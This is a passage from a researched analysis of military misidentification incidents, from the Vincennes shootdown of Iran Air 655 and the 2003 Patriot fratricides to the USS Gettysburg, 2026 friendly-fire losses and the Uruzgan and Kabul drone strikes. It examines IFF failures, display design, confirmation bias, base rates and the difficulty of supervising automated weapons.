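The crew of the Vincennes took Flight 655's silence as strong evidence that it was a threat. The ship had sent repeated warnings on two distress frequencies, one military and one international. Fogarty's summary lists five military and four international warnings, while Cox counts seven and three. The Navy had briefed arriving ships that commercial aircraft would not answer on the military frequency, so only the international warnings had much chance of reaching the pilot.

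Even those warnings were easy to miss. They addressed an "unidentified" or "unknown" aircraft and gave its course, speed and altitude, but not the transponder code that the pilot had entered before take-off. Only the last one, from the frigate USS Sides, included a code. The pilot was busy with the climb and with air traffic control, and the inquiry thought he probably wasn't monitoring the distress frequency. The cruiser couldn't easily call the controllers either, because US ships in the Gulf each had only one suitable radio, which could take more than an hour to retune.

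Flight 655's silence was weak evidence of hostility. In the month before the shootdown, US ships in the Gulf had challenged 150 aircraft, only two of them commercial, so crews had little experience of how an airliner would respond. In June, a British Airways flight near Dubai obeyed a warship's instruction to turn and nearly collided with another airliner.

### A different reading aboard the Sides

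The Sides, about 18 miles from the Vincennes, tracked the same aircraft with a less advanced system. Its captain, Commander David Carlson, decided the aircraft was not a threat. He considered its path past his ship, the F-14's limited ability to attack ships, the lack of fighter radar signals and the behaviour of earlier flights. He also saw that it was at about 11,000 feet. Two of his crew identified it as a regular airliner and recalled telling the officer in charge of the ship's weapons, who did not remember hearing this.

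Carlson's decision was easier because the aircraft was flying towards the Vincennes but only crossing the path of his ship, the Sides, which was not in a gunfight. Still, some of his crew heard the Vincennes call the aircraft an F-14 and rejected the label, so it could have been identified correctly from the information available at the time.

Carlson's assessment was correct, but according to Cox he did not pass it on because he assumed that Aegis gave the Vincennes a better picture. Less could not offer a second opinion either, because his headquarters had no usable live data link and depended on reports from the cruiser.

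### "Scenario fulfilment"

Fogarty asked a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist to explain why the testimony differed from the tapes. Drawing on their advice, he suggested that the petty officer coordinating tactical information had unconsciously distorted the data to fit a scenario he already believed. The inquiry called this error "scenario fulfilment", a form of confirmation bias. On this account, the crew expected an attack, the Mode II signal seemed to confirm it, and they assumed an attacking aircraft would descend. The petty officer called out updates whenever the circuit was free and was eventually shouting.

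The theory fits the second IFF query well. But it can become a label for the error rather than an explanation of it, which is Dekker's complaint about "lost awareness". Fogarty offered two simpler possibilities. The range to the aircraft was falling, and the petty officer may have confused altitude with range on his display, or he may have called out ranges that others took for altitudes.

*Reconstructing Combat Decisions* (Roberts, 1992) quotes a draft report by a Navy medical team that visited the ship. The team thought it "highly implausible" that five or more people at separate displays would make the same mistake. But the witnesses might not have reached their conclusions independently, as Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, noted. One witness who reported a drop of 5,000 to 6,000 feet had no altitude reading on his console and had only heard about the drop.

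Roberts also describes a different explanation, from a 1992 thesis by Kristen Dotterway, an Air Force captain. The Vincennes first numbered the airliner 4474, then adopted the Sides' number for it, 4131. Soon afterwards, a British ship used 4474 for an American naval aircraft more than 100 miles away. In Cox's account, Rogers asked about 4474 and heard that it was descending at 450 knots, which was true of the naval aircraft.

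Some of the recorded data supports this. One operator called up 4474 for five seconds at 06:52, when that aircraft was flying at 448 knots, close to the 445 knots the crew later reported for the airliner. But the number had disappeared from the system by about 06:53:45, roughly when the inquiry thinks the false altitude reports to Rogers began. The petty officer who made those reports also remembered noticing the number change much earlier. Investigators could not recover the button presses at the consoles of Rogers and his air-warfare adviser, so they could not check whether either of them looked up the wrong aircraft. The reused number could explain the false speed and some of the earlier reports of a descent, but it is a less convincing explanation for the final ones.

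### Display, captain or warning

Aegis made the altitude error easy to make and hard to notice. The large screens that Rogers and his adviser watched could not display live altitude. It appeared only as a number on a small readout at each console, with no arrow or graph, so an operator had to remember earlier readings to know whether an aircraft was climbing. The large screens did show an "F-14" label that an operator had typed in.

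Poor design only partly explains why nobody checked. The adviser had the correct altitude on his console but told Rogers that the aircraft was descending. He later testified that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people" whom he knew to be reliable. For operations in the Gulf, Rogers had given this adviser much of the work usually done by the ship's air-defence coordinator. A less experienced officer filled the coordinator's post, which removed a second check on the reports.

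Critics blame Rogers's aggressiveness. Carlson believed the Vincennes had probably provoked the gunboat battle, according to *Stars and Stripes* (*Vincennes probably sought encounter officer contends*, 1989), and other officers had nicknamed the ship "Robo Cruiser". Cox writes that Rogers had repeatedly asked for a more active role and left his assigned station that morning. The record of the ship's movements supports this criticism. The decision to chase the boats helps explain why the crew had so little time, but it does not explain the false altitude. Rogers also had permission to fire at 20 miles and waited until the aircraft was about half that distance away, which suggests he was not looking for an excuse to shoot.

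The intelligence warnings certainly influenced the crew, as the adviser admitted. They had some basis, since Iranian fighters had flown from Bandar Abbas during a naval battle in April. But they contained little information about how often harmless aircraft took off from the same runway. F-14s had flown about one patrol a day from Bandar Abbas in the previous week, while the airline schedule for 3 July listed six flight numbers. The gunfight made a fighter more likely than on a quiet morning, but hardly likely enough for the crew to assume one was there. The warnings alone can't explain what happened either, because the Navy had also sent them to its other ships in the Gulf.

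The most convincing account combines these causes. Rogers's pursuit of the boats shortened the time for checking, the warnings made an F-14 seem likely, a stray signal appeared to confirm it, and the displays hid the climb from the people who most needed to see it. In Endsley's terms, the operator who saw the stray signal but attached it to the wrong aircraft made an error of comprehension (level 2). The altitude error was one of perception (level 1), whether the petty officer misread the altitude or others misheard him. The crew had forecast an attack (level 3) before either error, and this probably encouraged both. Rogers's conclusion followed fairly reasonably from what he had been told, so studying only his reasoning would miss most of what went wrong.

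### What the Navy changed

Fogarty recommended giving the large screens an option to show altitude and making the IFF listening area follow the selected aircraft. He also wanted crews to practise telling airliners from attackers, for example by having some target drones fly like commercial aircraft. In the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Air Incident*, a former captain of an Aegis cruiser said that the Navy's preoccupation with fighting the Soviet Union had left sailors poorly prepared for the Gulf's mixed traffic. Nobody was disciplined, Rogers later received a medal, and the United States eventually paid compensation to settle a case at the World Court.

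In October 1988, five psychologists told Congress that stress and complex technology had contributed to the shootdown. Congress then funded a research programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS). Roberts points out that the psychologists had relied on Fogarty's report, which said only that stress "may" have played a major role. Later studies gradually came to treat this possibility as established, citing the Vincennes as an example of how stress affects decisions.

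TADMUS researchers built a laboratory with six workstations that imitated the control room of an Aegis cruiser. Navy teams worked through ambiguous air-defence scenarios while researchers recorded their decisions, communication and errors. The programme also developed a prototype decision aid with six display modules. One plotted an aircraft's recent path and altitude, so that operators could see whether it was climbing. Another set out the evidence for and against a suspected threat, which might have made the Vincennes crew less likely to forget that the second IFF query had found no military code.

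The programme trained teams to share information before someone asked for it and to correct one another's mistakes. McCarthy, Johnston and Paris describe a self-paced course for use aboard ships that taught both facts and procedures. In one experiment, training of this kind significantly changed how teams performed, but the researchers found no conclusive effect from the level of stress they imposed. This result makes the training easier to defend than the theory that inspired it, but it doesn't show that stress was harmless aboard the Vincennes, since no laboratory can reproduce the fear of being killed.

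After seven years, researchers still had to test the new displays and the training together. *Toward Assessing the Impact of TADMUS Decision Support System and Training*, by Johnston, Paris and Smith, set out plans for doing so. Such tests can measure whether a team in a scripted scenario notices that an aircraft is climbing, but not how many airliners the changes have saved, because mistakes like the Vincennes's are too rare to give a reliable figure.

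### The value of a correct reading

Aegis correctly measured the airliner's altitude, speed and transponder code, but it was not designed to identify the type of aircraft, so the crew had to do that. Fogarty thought Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the system's data. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, thought the final false report of a descent "may have been pivotal".

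Crowe disagreed, arguing that an aircraft nine miles away at 13,000 feet could still have attacked, that a fighter could use a civilian code or airway as cover, and that Rogers had every right to suspect the aircraft "until proved otherwise". If Crowe was right, reading the altitude correctly would probably not have saved Flight 655, because the crew had no agreed way to decide that an approaching aircraft was harmless. The rules of engagement normally required positive identification but made an exception for hostile intent, which the crew inferred partly from a mistaken identification.

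A correct reading therefore helps little unless it reaches the person deciding and can change the decision. Better displays could get the reading to that person. Whether it could change the decision depended on the Navy's rules, and Crist ordered a correction to the instruction that had labelled every aircraft from Iran an assumed enemy. Fogarty wrote that US ships would probably not treat an aircraft above 25,000 feet as a threat, but Flight 655, on a half-hour flight across the Gulf, was cleared to climb only to 14,000 feet.

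## Patriot missiles and friendly aircraft, 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the computers in US Army Patriot batteries showed enemy missiles that did not exist, and the crews had little time or information to check. This was the reverse of the error aboard the Vincennes, where the computer had the right altitude and people reported the wrong one. Patriots shot down a British Tornado in March and a US Navy F/A-18 in April, killing three airmen. A US F-16 pilot also attacked a Patriot radar, mistaking it for an enemy one.

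### How the system labels a track

A Patriot battery has a radar, a control station and several launchers, and it can shoot down both aircraft and missiles. The radar follows a moving object, or "track", and the computer compares its speed, altitude, angle of descent and other behaviour with rules that engineers wrote in advance. The system also sends an IFF query and factors in whether the object answers. According to MIT Technology Review, the screen then shows the computer's conclusions as icons, so the crew see a symbol for a missile but never the object itself.

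*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes two ways of running Patriot. In semi-automatic mode, the system fires only if an operator authorises the shot. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it, which puts the human "on the loop". Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, had worked on Patriot for more than 35 years by 2017.

### The Tornado

On the night of 22 March 2003, two Royal Air Force Tornados were flying back from Iraq to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. One had just started its descent, at about 18,000 feet, when a Patriot missile hit it and killed both crew members. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British board of inquiry.

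The battery's crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol appeared for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar transmissions. It seemed to be coming straight at them. They sent an IFF query and got no answer. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired in self-defence, as their rules of engagement allowed.

The Tornado matched the computer's description of an anti-radiation missile because the description was very broad. It was meant to cover the many such missiles available worldwide, while the board thought it should have concentrated on those Iraq was known to have. A jet coming down to land can briefly follow much the same path as a missile diving at a nearby radar. The board believed that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. But waiting is dangerous if the missile is real, and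 the Army had trained its crews to "react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system".

FlightGlobal quotes a US Central Command report that called the operators newly trained, whereas the British board called them fully trained. Both may be accurate. The board criticised the training for focusing on generic threats and giving too little attention to recognising false alarms. The Cove, an Australian Army website, points out that the Tornado was flying as one of a pair, which might have made a crew with different training suspicious.

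Identification friend or foe (IFF) failed on both the Patriot battery and the Tornado. Coalition aircraft used an encrypted code, Mode 4, and an unencrypted one, Mode 1. The battery could send Mode 4 queries but did not have the Mode 1 codes loaded. The Tornado's equipment had passed a Mode 4 check on the ground, but the board found no firm evidence that it answered any query during the mission. The most likely cause was a power failure that might not have triggered a cockpit warning. There were procedures for flying home without IFF, but the crew could not follow them without knowing about the fault. The board counted the missing Mode 1 codes as a contributory factor, though a power failure might have disabled both modes anyway.

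A correct encrypted reply is strong evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but silence is much weaker evidence that it is hostile, especially when friendly aircraft often fail to answer, as they did in 2003. A task force of the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that Mode 4, the encrypted identification system, had "performed very poorly", as it had in many training exercises. The task force was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. Patriot's rules still counted silence as one of the signs that a target was a missile.

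The crew also had almost no other source of information. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they relied on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery. The board thought a wider picture of the airspace would probably have helped the crew recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder. The people who wrote the return procedures could also have helped by routing aircraft away from the batteries.

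The board made 12 recommendations, including research into how the Tornado's IFF failed and closer coordination of airspace use. The head of RAF Strike Command added three more: every aircraft should test its IFF with a controller after take-off, the cockpit warning should cover every kind of IFF failure, and a review of doctrine should improve airspace coordination and liaison between the forces involved.

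### The F/A-18 and the F-16

After the Tornado was lost, Patriot units put their launchers on standby. The computer could stay in automatic mode, but it could not fire until somebody returned a launcher to "ready". Hawley thinks commanders wanted a second look before each shot.

In April, electromagnetic interference made the system report a ballistic missile that was not there. The tactical director, an officer at battalion headquarters, ordered the batteries, "Bring your launchers to ready." The director only wanted them to prepare, but they were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired. The director either did not know about the automatic mode or forgot.

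The interceptor was a type that switches on its own radar seeker near the target. It detected an F/A-18 instead of a ballistic missile and hit the aircraft, killing the pilot, whom The Register (2004) names as Nathan White. He was returning to the aircraft carrier USS Kitty Hawk.

According to official summaries, the system classified the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. In Hawley's account, the aircraft never matched a missile's profile, but flew into the path of a Patriot fired at a false track. An IFF query could not have cleared that track, because there was no aircraft there to reply. A narrower definition of a threat might have saved the Tornado, but saving the F/A-18 required a system that could detect interference, or a director who knew what the order would do.

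An Army board recommended a reprimand for the director, who had not aborted the interceptor in flight. Hawley considered the recommendation unfair and attributed it to hindsight. The Air Force, which controlled Patriot operations, then barred the batteries from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for crews to get permission, so the restriction took Patriot almost entirely out of the war. Iraq happened not to fire any more missiles that Patriot needed to stop.

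In the F-16 incident, the Patriot was the target, and neither side could reliably identify itself to the other. Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths* reports that a Patriot mistakenly tracked the US fighter, whose pilot attacked the Patriot's radar, believing it belonged to an enemy missile battery.

### Nine missiles among 41,000 flights

Patriot did well against its intended targets. The Defense Science Board counted nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened defended areas. Patriots engaged all nine, destroying eight and probably the ninth. In the same 30 days, coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights. That is about 4,600 friendly flights for every enemy missile, though the board's task force gave the ratio as 4,000.

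The arithmetic of the flagged cars at the checkpoint applies here too, with real targets far rarer. Suppose that the system correctly labels all nine missiles and has the same chance of mislabelling each friendly flight:

| Chance of mislabelling a friendly flight | Friendly flights labelled as missiles | Share of labelled targets that are enemy missiles |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 410 | 2% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 41 | 18% |
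| 1 in 4,600 | 9 | 50% |
| 1 in 20,500 | 2 | 82% |

A system that correctly identified 99.9% of friendly flights would therefore present its crew with more than four friendly targets for every enemy one. The last row is close to what happened, if the F/A-18 counts as a mislabelled flight. Most of Patriot's targets were enemy missiles, nine in all, which had no crew, so all the aircrew it killed were friendly.

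The risk to a flight near a battery was probably higher than 1 in 20,500, because many of the 41,000 flights presumably never came within range and no Patriot fired after the F/A-18's loss. The risk was also far greater for a jet that had a dead transponder and was descending towards a battery than for one flying past with a working transponder.

The task force similarly pointed to the number of chances for error. About 60 Patriot units were deployed, so if each had tracked each flight once, they would have made nearly 2.5 million observations. A one-in-a-million error would then occur two or three times on average.

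All nine missiles were ballistic. The task force mentioned no real anti-radiation missile, so in its account the only target that Patriots shot down after it was identified as one was the Tornado. A crew that knew how rarely the symbol was likely to be right would have had good reason to hesitate. Nobody could have known this for certain on the third night of the war, but planners could have estimated how many anti-radiation missiles Iraq had and how many friendly jets would cross the same airspace.

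The task force also criticised the links between Patriot, radar aircraft and Aegis ships. These systems did not routinely share and match their tracks, although people assumed they did, and a battery could be "very much alone". Patriot's largely automatic procedures suited a heavy missile attack, which never came. The task force wanted a repaired Mode 4, safe corridors for returning aircraft and more control for operators.

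### Why supervising a machine takes more skill

More control helps only if operators can use it well, and Hawley is pessimistic about that. He argues that automation often demands more expertise than manual operation. His reasons resemble Bainbridge's. A supervisor gets little practice at the job but must still be able to correct a rare mistake, in Patriot's case within seconds. Long periods without trouble also encourage too much trust in the system. Simulators help, but trainers find it hard to reproduce the extreme situations in which the supervisor matters most.

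According to Hawley's history of Patriot, its automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where there were few friendly aircraft to hit. Patriot worked lower down, among ordinary air traffic. Early studies Hawley took part in suggested the automatic mode was too "brittle" for use against aircraft, meaning it handled unusual or ambiguous cases badly. The Army initially told crews not to use it.

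In the 1991 Gulf War, Patriot crews used automatic mode against Iraqi Scud missiles because people could not react fast enough. Despite anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft, the Army came home confident in the system. It then cut training and put less experienced people in the control stations. Hawley warned about over-reliance on automation in a 1992 paper. After the 2003 shootdowns, a member of the Army's investigating team told him that the paper had "predicted everything".

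The Army recognised part of the problem. In a briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), it admitted that 12 years of concentrating on ballistic missiles had weakened operators' situational awareness. In 2004, Major General Michael Vane, head of the Army's air defence branch, asked Hawley's laboratory how crews could stay alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

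The Army then added more oversight to the decision to fire. It added cases like those of 2003 to its training and taught operators to question the computer's labels. Hawley thought that perhaps the most important change was the admission that the system could be wrong. But by 2017 the Army had not lengthened training much, and it still moved operators to other jobs before they became truly proficient. In tests of new software, crews still made mistakes like those of 2003, especially when events did not follow the script.

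Hawley's argument explains the F/A-18 shootdown better than the Tornado one. In the F/A-18 case, a director who thoroughly understood automatic mode would probably have given a different order. A more expert Patriot crew might have questioned the symbol that represented the Tornado, but they would still have had only a minute to decide, no transponder signal and, without a working radio link, hardly any outside information.

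Better engineering might have prevented both. *Machine Failing* (2024) argues that flaws in how the military buys and develops software contribute to accidents, and uses the Patriot incidents as one of its four cases. Hawley makes the related complaint that the Pentagon settles a system's requirements early and does most of its testing when the design is nearly finished, so discoveries about how people use the system come too late to change much.

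He does not want to abolish automatic defences. A large missile attack could overwhelm people who insisted on approving every shot, and a crew that distrusts a good system can also get people killed. But he warns that an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic, regardless of the rules on human control.

### The USS Gettysburg, 2024

On 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg made a very similar mistake when it shot down a US Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet. The Gettysburg, which is of the same class as the Vincennes, was defending the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The Houthis, an Iran-backed group in Yemen, had fired drones and anti-ship missiles at the carrier's group that night. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* draws on the Navy's inquiry, which came out in December 2025.

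The Gettysburg's crew mistook an F/A-18 for a Houthi cruise missile as the jet approached the carrier to land. The two aviators saw the ship's interceptor turn towards them and ejected just before it struck. The ship then fired at another F/A-18, and the missile passed one or two plane lengths behind it. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) adds that the crew targeted a third jet but did not fire.

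As with the Tornado, returning to base meant flying towards the people guarding it, and IFF had failed unnoticed. This time the fault was in the ship's IFF, which had broken down intermittently during the deployment. The sailors on watch did not realise it was not working that night. Link 16, a data network that shares the positions of ships and aircraft, had also failed for about three hours that evening. The crew had reduced radar coverage while a helicopter landed, and a radar plane overhead also had problems.

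The Gettysburg's crew believed that all friendly aircraft had already landed, and they had tagged the two jets they fired at as "unknown". Unlike the operators in 2003, who trusted a label that the computer gave them, the crew assumed the jets were not friendly because they had not shown up as friendly.

Somebody then called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." According to Air Force Times, the battle watch captain did not give the order to hold fire until almost five minutes after the first report of an engagement.

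Investigators wrote that the ship's captain, Justin Hodges, had "low situational awareness" and that his team could not help him regain it. Alone, this finding would be open to Dekker's objection that the phrase merely renames the error, but the investigators also explained where the awareness might have come from. The Gettysburg had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier group and had taken no part in planning that day's strikes on Yemen. Reports of its equipment faults had not properly reached senior commanders.

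The inquiry still held Hodges responsible, judging that the information available to him did not justify the shot. The Navy removed him from command in January 2025 but withheld the names of others involved and any punishments. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, acknowledged that he had failed to assess the combined effect of the group's equipment and training problems.

The Navy has since found that the IFF fault affected other ships, spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis defects, and started 15 training initiatives. A senior officer quoted by TWZ praised contractors for fixing the software quickly. After the repairs, a missing IFF reply should be a better sign that an aircraft is not friendly, but crews will still need to know when the equipment has failed.

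### Misidentifications in 2026

On 26 February 2026, the US military used a laser to shoot down a "seemingly threatening" drone in Texas, near the Mexican border. Lawmakers said the drone belonged to US Customs and Border Protection (Funk and Toropin, 2026).

Four days later, early in the US war with Iran, three American F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait. All six crew members survived. US Central Command initially blamed "Kuwaiti air defenses", which suggested a missile battery. But Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* reported that suspicion had moved to a Kuwaiti fighter. Air Force Times' *Congressional report tallies 42 US aircraft lost or damaged* (2026) later stated that a Kuwaiti F/A-18 had shot down all three.

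A former US fighter pilot told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the mistake was "perplexing". Pilots should query an unknown aircraft by IFF and, if it does not reply, get close enough to identify it by sight. The lack of a reply would not by itself justify an attack. It was unclear whether the F-15Es' transponders were on. Unlike a Patriot crew, a fighter pilot may be able to see the target, so a computer's symbol cannot fully explain such errors.

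Kuwaiti forces were already tense because an Iranian drone had killed six US soldiers in the country the day before. Binnie (2026), in *Iranian F-5 pilots claim credit for Kuwaiti friendly fire shootdowns*, reports that three Iranian airmen claimed their raid on a US base in Kuwait had caused the confusion. Central Command said that Iranian aircraft were attacking at the time. However, the airmen said their raid took place on the second day of the war, and the shootdown happened on the morning of the third.

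On 4 December 2026, an American F-16 crashed near the Strait of Hormuz after another US aircraft fired on it. Its pilot ejected safely. Toropin (2026), in *F-16 crashed in the Mideast after ‘incorrect targeting’ by another US aircraft*, reports that Iran had just launched drones and missiles towards shipping and US forces in the area. Two days later, Central Command attributed the loss to "incorrect targeting" and said it was still investigating.

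## Drone surveillance and mistaken strikes: Uruzgan 2010 and Kabul 2021

The crews aboard the Vincennes and in the Patriot batteries had minutes or less to decide what they had detected. Two later US strikes in Afghanistan, which killed only civilians, are harder to blame on haste. In February 2010, US forces watched three vehicles in Uruzgan province for almost four hours before helicopters destroyed them. In August 2021, they followed a white car around Kabul for about eight hours before a drone fired a missile at it.

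In both cases, the Americans had good reason to expect an attack, but they suspected the wrong people. An operator aboard the Vincennes had made a similar mistake when he attributed a stray signal to an airliner.

The Uruzgan strike is much better documented than the Kabul strike. Cloud, Moore and Welsh (2011) published the military's record of what the drone crew said to each other and over the radio in *Transcripts of U.S. drone attack*. Major General Timothy McHale's investigation runs to about 2,000 pages and includes 57 interviews. Holder (2021) writes in *The Compliance Trap and the Protection of Civilians* that the public had no comparable record of any other armed drone operation.

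### Three vehicles before dawn

At about 03:00 on 21 February 2010, helicopters landed a dozen US special forces soldiers and some 50 Afghan soldiers and police near the village of Khod. They had come to find a bomb factory but had to wait for daylight to search. Meanwhile, they intercepted radio messages telling Taliban fighters to gather for an attack. Another US team had fought a two-day battle in the area the previous November, according to the geographer Derek Gregory, who reconstructs the night from McHale's files in *Under Afghan Skies (3)*, published on Geographical Imaginations.

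Shortly before 05:00, the crew of an AC-130 gunship found vehicles five or six kilometres to the north, heading roughly towards Khod. The vehicles carried more than 30 villagers. The Week's *Anatomy of a tragic error* reports that some were going to see relatives or get medical care, while others were students returning to their studies or shopkeepers going to buy stock in Kabul. They were Hazaras, an ethnic group the Taliban had persecuted, and most were probably more afraid of the Taliban than of the Americans. They were travelling together in the dark for safety.

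An air controller on the ground at Khod relayed messages between the aircraft and the captain in charge. He replied at once that "those vehicles are bad" and added that they would have to work on "trying to get enough to engage". The only link between the vehicles and the intercepted messages was that they were in the same area.

The gunship's crew could not make out who was on board, so they suggested bringing in a Predator drone with a better camera. The drone's pilot, camera operator and intelligence coordinator were at an air base in Nevada. The controller asked them to look for weapons, a much narrower task than finding out who the passengers were. Within minutes, the pilot reported "definite tactical movement". He later told McHale he meant that the people were not moving randomly, as he would expect normal civilians to.

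Over the next few hours, the crew and the troops on the ground found a hostile meaning in almost everything the passengers did:

| What they saw | How they read it | The likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles met before dawn and flashed their headlights | Fighters were gathering | Villagers were meeting for a long drive |
| No rifles were visible under the passengers' clothes | The passengers were hiding them | They had no rifles |
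| Someone seemed to be struggling in the back of a truck | "Potential use of human shields" | Unclear, though image analysts had just reported a man helping a child into a vehicle |
| The passengers stopped to pray | The Taliban were preparing for battle | It was time for the dawn prayer |
| The vehicles turned away from Khod | They were circling round to attack from the side | They were continuing their journey |

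The crew and the image analysts eventually reported three rifles. Holder writes that all three sightings were wrong.

### How children became adolescents

The image analysts, known as screeners, watched the same video at an air base in Florida. They typed what they saw into a chat room, the coordinator in Nevada read it out, and the pilot radioed it to the controller, who told the captain. The Predator crew was the only link between the screeners and the troops, according to HuffPost's *Kill Chain*, an extract from a book on drone warfare. The captain had chosen not to bring a portable video receiver, so he depended on other people's descriptions.

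At 05:36, the screeners reported at least one child near one of the vehicles. The camera operator swore and said he doubted that children would be out at that hour. The pilot complained that the screeners were quicker to report children than rifles. When the screeners then reported two children, the pilot told the controller about "two possible children". An intelligence sergeant later insisted that all reports of children before the strike had been tentative, but the messages he read into McHale's record did not contain the word "possible".

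The subject of children came up again two hours later, at 07:38, when the pilot reported 21 "military-aged males", no females and two possible children. The controller asked whether "children" meant teenagers or toddlers. The camera operator guessed about 12, without consulting the screeners, and the pilot passed on "potential adolescents". The screeners agreed, then reduced the number from two to one. The controller replied that a 12- or 13-year-old with a weapon "is just as dangerous".

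In about two minutes, the people in that exchange had replaced a word that suggested a family with one that could describe a fighter, although nobody had reported a child with a weapon and the video hadn't changed. The controller told McHale that a "military-aged male" could be as young as 13. Village elders later said that the dead included boys aged three and four.

The report of "no females" also overstated what the video showed. An accurate report would have said that nobody had recognised a woman on it. The camera usually showed the lead pickup and part of the second vehicle, and the people visible in the back of the pickup were men. The women and younger children were in the other two vehicles, where the screeners could see them only when they got out. One survivor said that both men and women had got out to pray, but the drone was filming in infrared, so they all appeared as pale shapes.

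### The detour

After the prayer, the vehicles turned west, away from Khod. The captain believed that two US jets flying overhead had frightened the passengers. At 07:08, the controller said they were either trying to "flank us" or "continuing west to avoid contact". The Predator crew considered the same two possibilities, both of which depended on the passengers being fighters.

The screeners thought the vehicles were leaving. One typed that they seemed to be "evading the area", and the coordinator answered that it was too soon to tell. She then wrote that they were "too far away from blue forces to be flanking" (blue forces are the Americans and their allies). The crew never passed this on to the controller.

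The pilot later defended the flanking theory as "the most conservative call" because it was the safest assumption for the troops. An officer on McHale's team objected that he would take "conservative" to mean not firing. The controller told investigators that the convoy could have "travelled north" to prevent the attack.

The loose US definition of an imminent threat made the detour easier to explain away. Holder argues that the Americans could keep calling the threat imminent as long as the vehicles might turn back a valley or a day's drive later. Estimates of the vehicles' driving time to Khod ranged from 15 minutes (the captain) to about three hours (a helicopter pilot). One of McHale's investigators calculated that they were about 5.5 kilometres from Khod when first seen and 15 when the helicopters hit them. Other accounts put the final distance at 12 to 21 kilometres.

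### Doubts at headquarters

The special forces headquarters in Kandahar also had the video. A junior captain with three weeks in the post ran its operations room overnight while all three more senior officers slept. His replacement arrived at 07:35, noticed that the vehicles were moving away and sent for a military lawyer, Captain Brad Cowan.

Cowan saw no sign of hostile intent. He thought that any child the screeners could recognise on such poor video must be quite young, and he didn't regard a few rifles as suspicious in a country where "everybody has a weapon". He recommended a show of force instead of an airstrike. The headquarters commander agreed to send a different helicopter team to stop and search the vehicles.

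That plan would probably have saved the passengers, but nobody told the captain at Khod about it. Meanwhile, he had heard that women and children were leaving nearby villages, which he took as a sign of an impending attack. He had also heard that a second group of fighters was approaching from the south, and he decided that the convoy was about to complete an encirclement. He said he had warned headquarters between 08:20 and 08:30 that he was going to attack, but the log McHale's team received ended at 06:50. The officer on duty insisted that he would have stopped the strike had he known.

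A more senior officer, Colonel Gus Benton, had instead telephoned Kandahar from Bagram air base to urge a strike, believing that the vehicles were still closing on Khod. When an investigator later pointed out that a symbol in the corner of the video showed their direction, Benton replied, "I missed that."

The helicopter crews knew even less. The captain had asked for aircraft as a precaution, but other headquarters passed the request on as if his troops were already under fire. One crew said over the radio that it was responding to trucks "with heavy weapons", though nobody had seen any such weapons. According to Dead Wild Roses' *Murder, by the numbers* (2015), the crews heard about three weapons and 21 military-aged males but nothing about adolescents or children.

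The attack came at 08:46. Survivors did not try to flee, and within six minutes someone reported seeing women. The US military counted 15 or 16 dead and 12 wounded, while the elders counted 23 dead.

### What the investigators concluded

McHale blamed the Predator crew and the headquarters. U.S. Forces-Afghanistan's *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (2010) says the crew "ignored or downplayed" information that the convoy was not an attacking force, and that poorly run command posts failed to give the captain the evidence and analysis he needed. The captain did not clearly understand who was in the vehicles or where they were going. General Stanley McChrystal, who commanded US forces in Afghanistan, reprimanded four officers and admonished two more. The Los Angeles Times (2011) reported that McHale found no fault with the screeners.

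Air Force investigators were less critical of the pilot. They said he had acted responsibly by reporting the convoy's position and leaving the captain to judge whether it was flanking or fleeing. This is a weak defence, because the crew had not told the captain the screeners' opinion on that question.

McHale concluded that the strike complied with the rules of engagement but violated the intent of McChrystal's directive on reducing civilian deaths. Holder thinks this misses the deeper problem. He argues that the crew and controller decided early on that the passengers were Taliban, then spent the rest of the morning gathering the evidence of weapons, adult men and a threatening movement that they needed to make a strike lawful. He thinks this task gave them little reason to wonder whether any of the passengers were civilians, though he does not claim that they knowingly targeted civilians.

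The transcript supports this well. But the same rules delayed the attack for nearly four hours, and Cowan relied on them when he advised against it. He could do so because he was judging whether the evidence showed hostile intent, while the crew was looking for evidence that would. His testimony also shows that the word "imminent" did little to constrain anyone. Although he had opposed the strike, he told McHale that the vehicles had met the definition of an imminent threat "at all times".

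### The white Corolla in Kabul

On 26 August 2021, during the US withdrawal from Afghanistan, a suicide bomber at Kabul airport killed 13 US troops and about 170 Afghans. Three days later, US officials had intelligence that another attack was coming and would involve a white Toyota Corolla. Analysts saw such a car stop at what they believed was an Islamic State compound and began to follow it (Khan, 2023, *Military Investigation Reveals How the U.S. Botched a Drone Strike in Kabul*).

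The driver was Zemari Ahmadi, a 43-year-old employee of Nutrition and Education International, an American aid organisation. Roque reports in *USAF inspector general recommends airstrike procedure changes* that the officers and analysts tracking him worked in a strike cell in Qatar. They watched him drive, stop and carry things, and interpreted this as preparation for a bombing. Truthout reports that they mistook containers of water in his car for explosives.

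The missile killed Ahmadi and nine others, seven of them under 18 according to CIVIC, an organisation that works to protect civilians in war. CIVIC lists three of his children, aged 20, 16 and 10; a 30-year-old cousin; and five more children aged two to seven.

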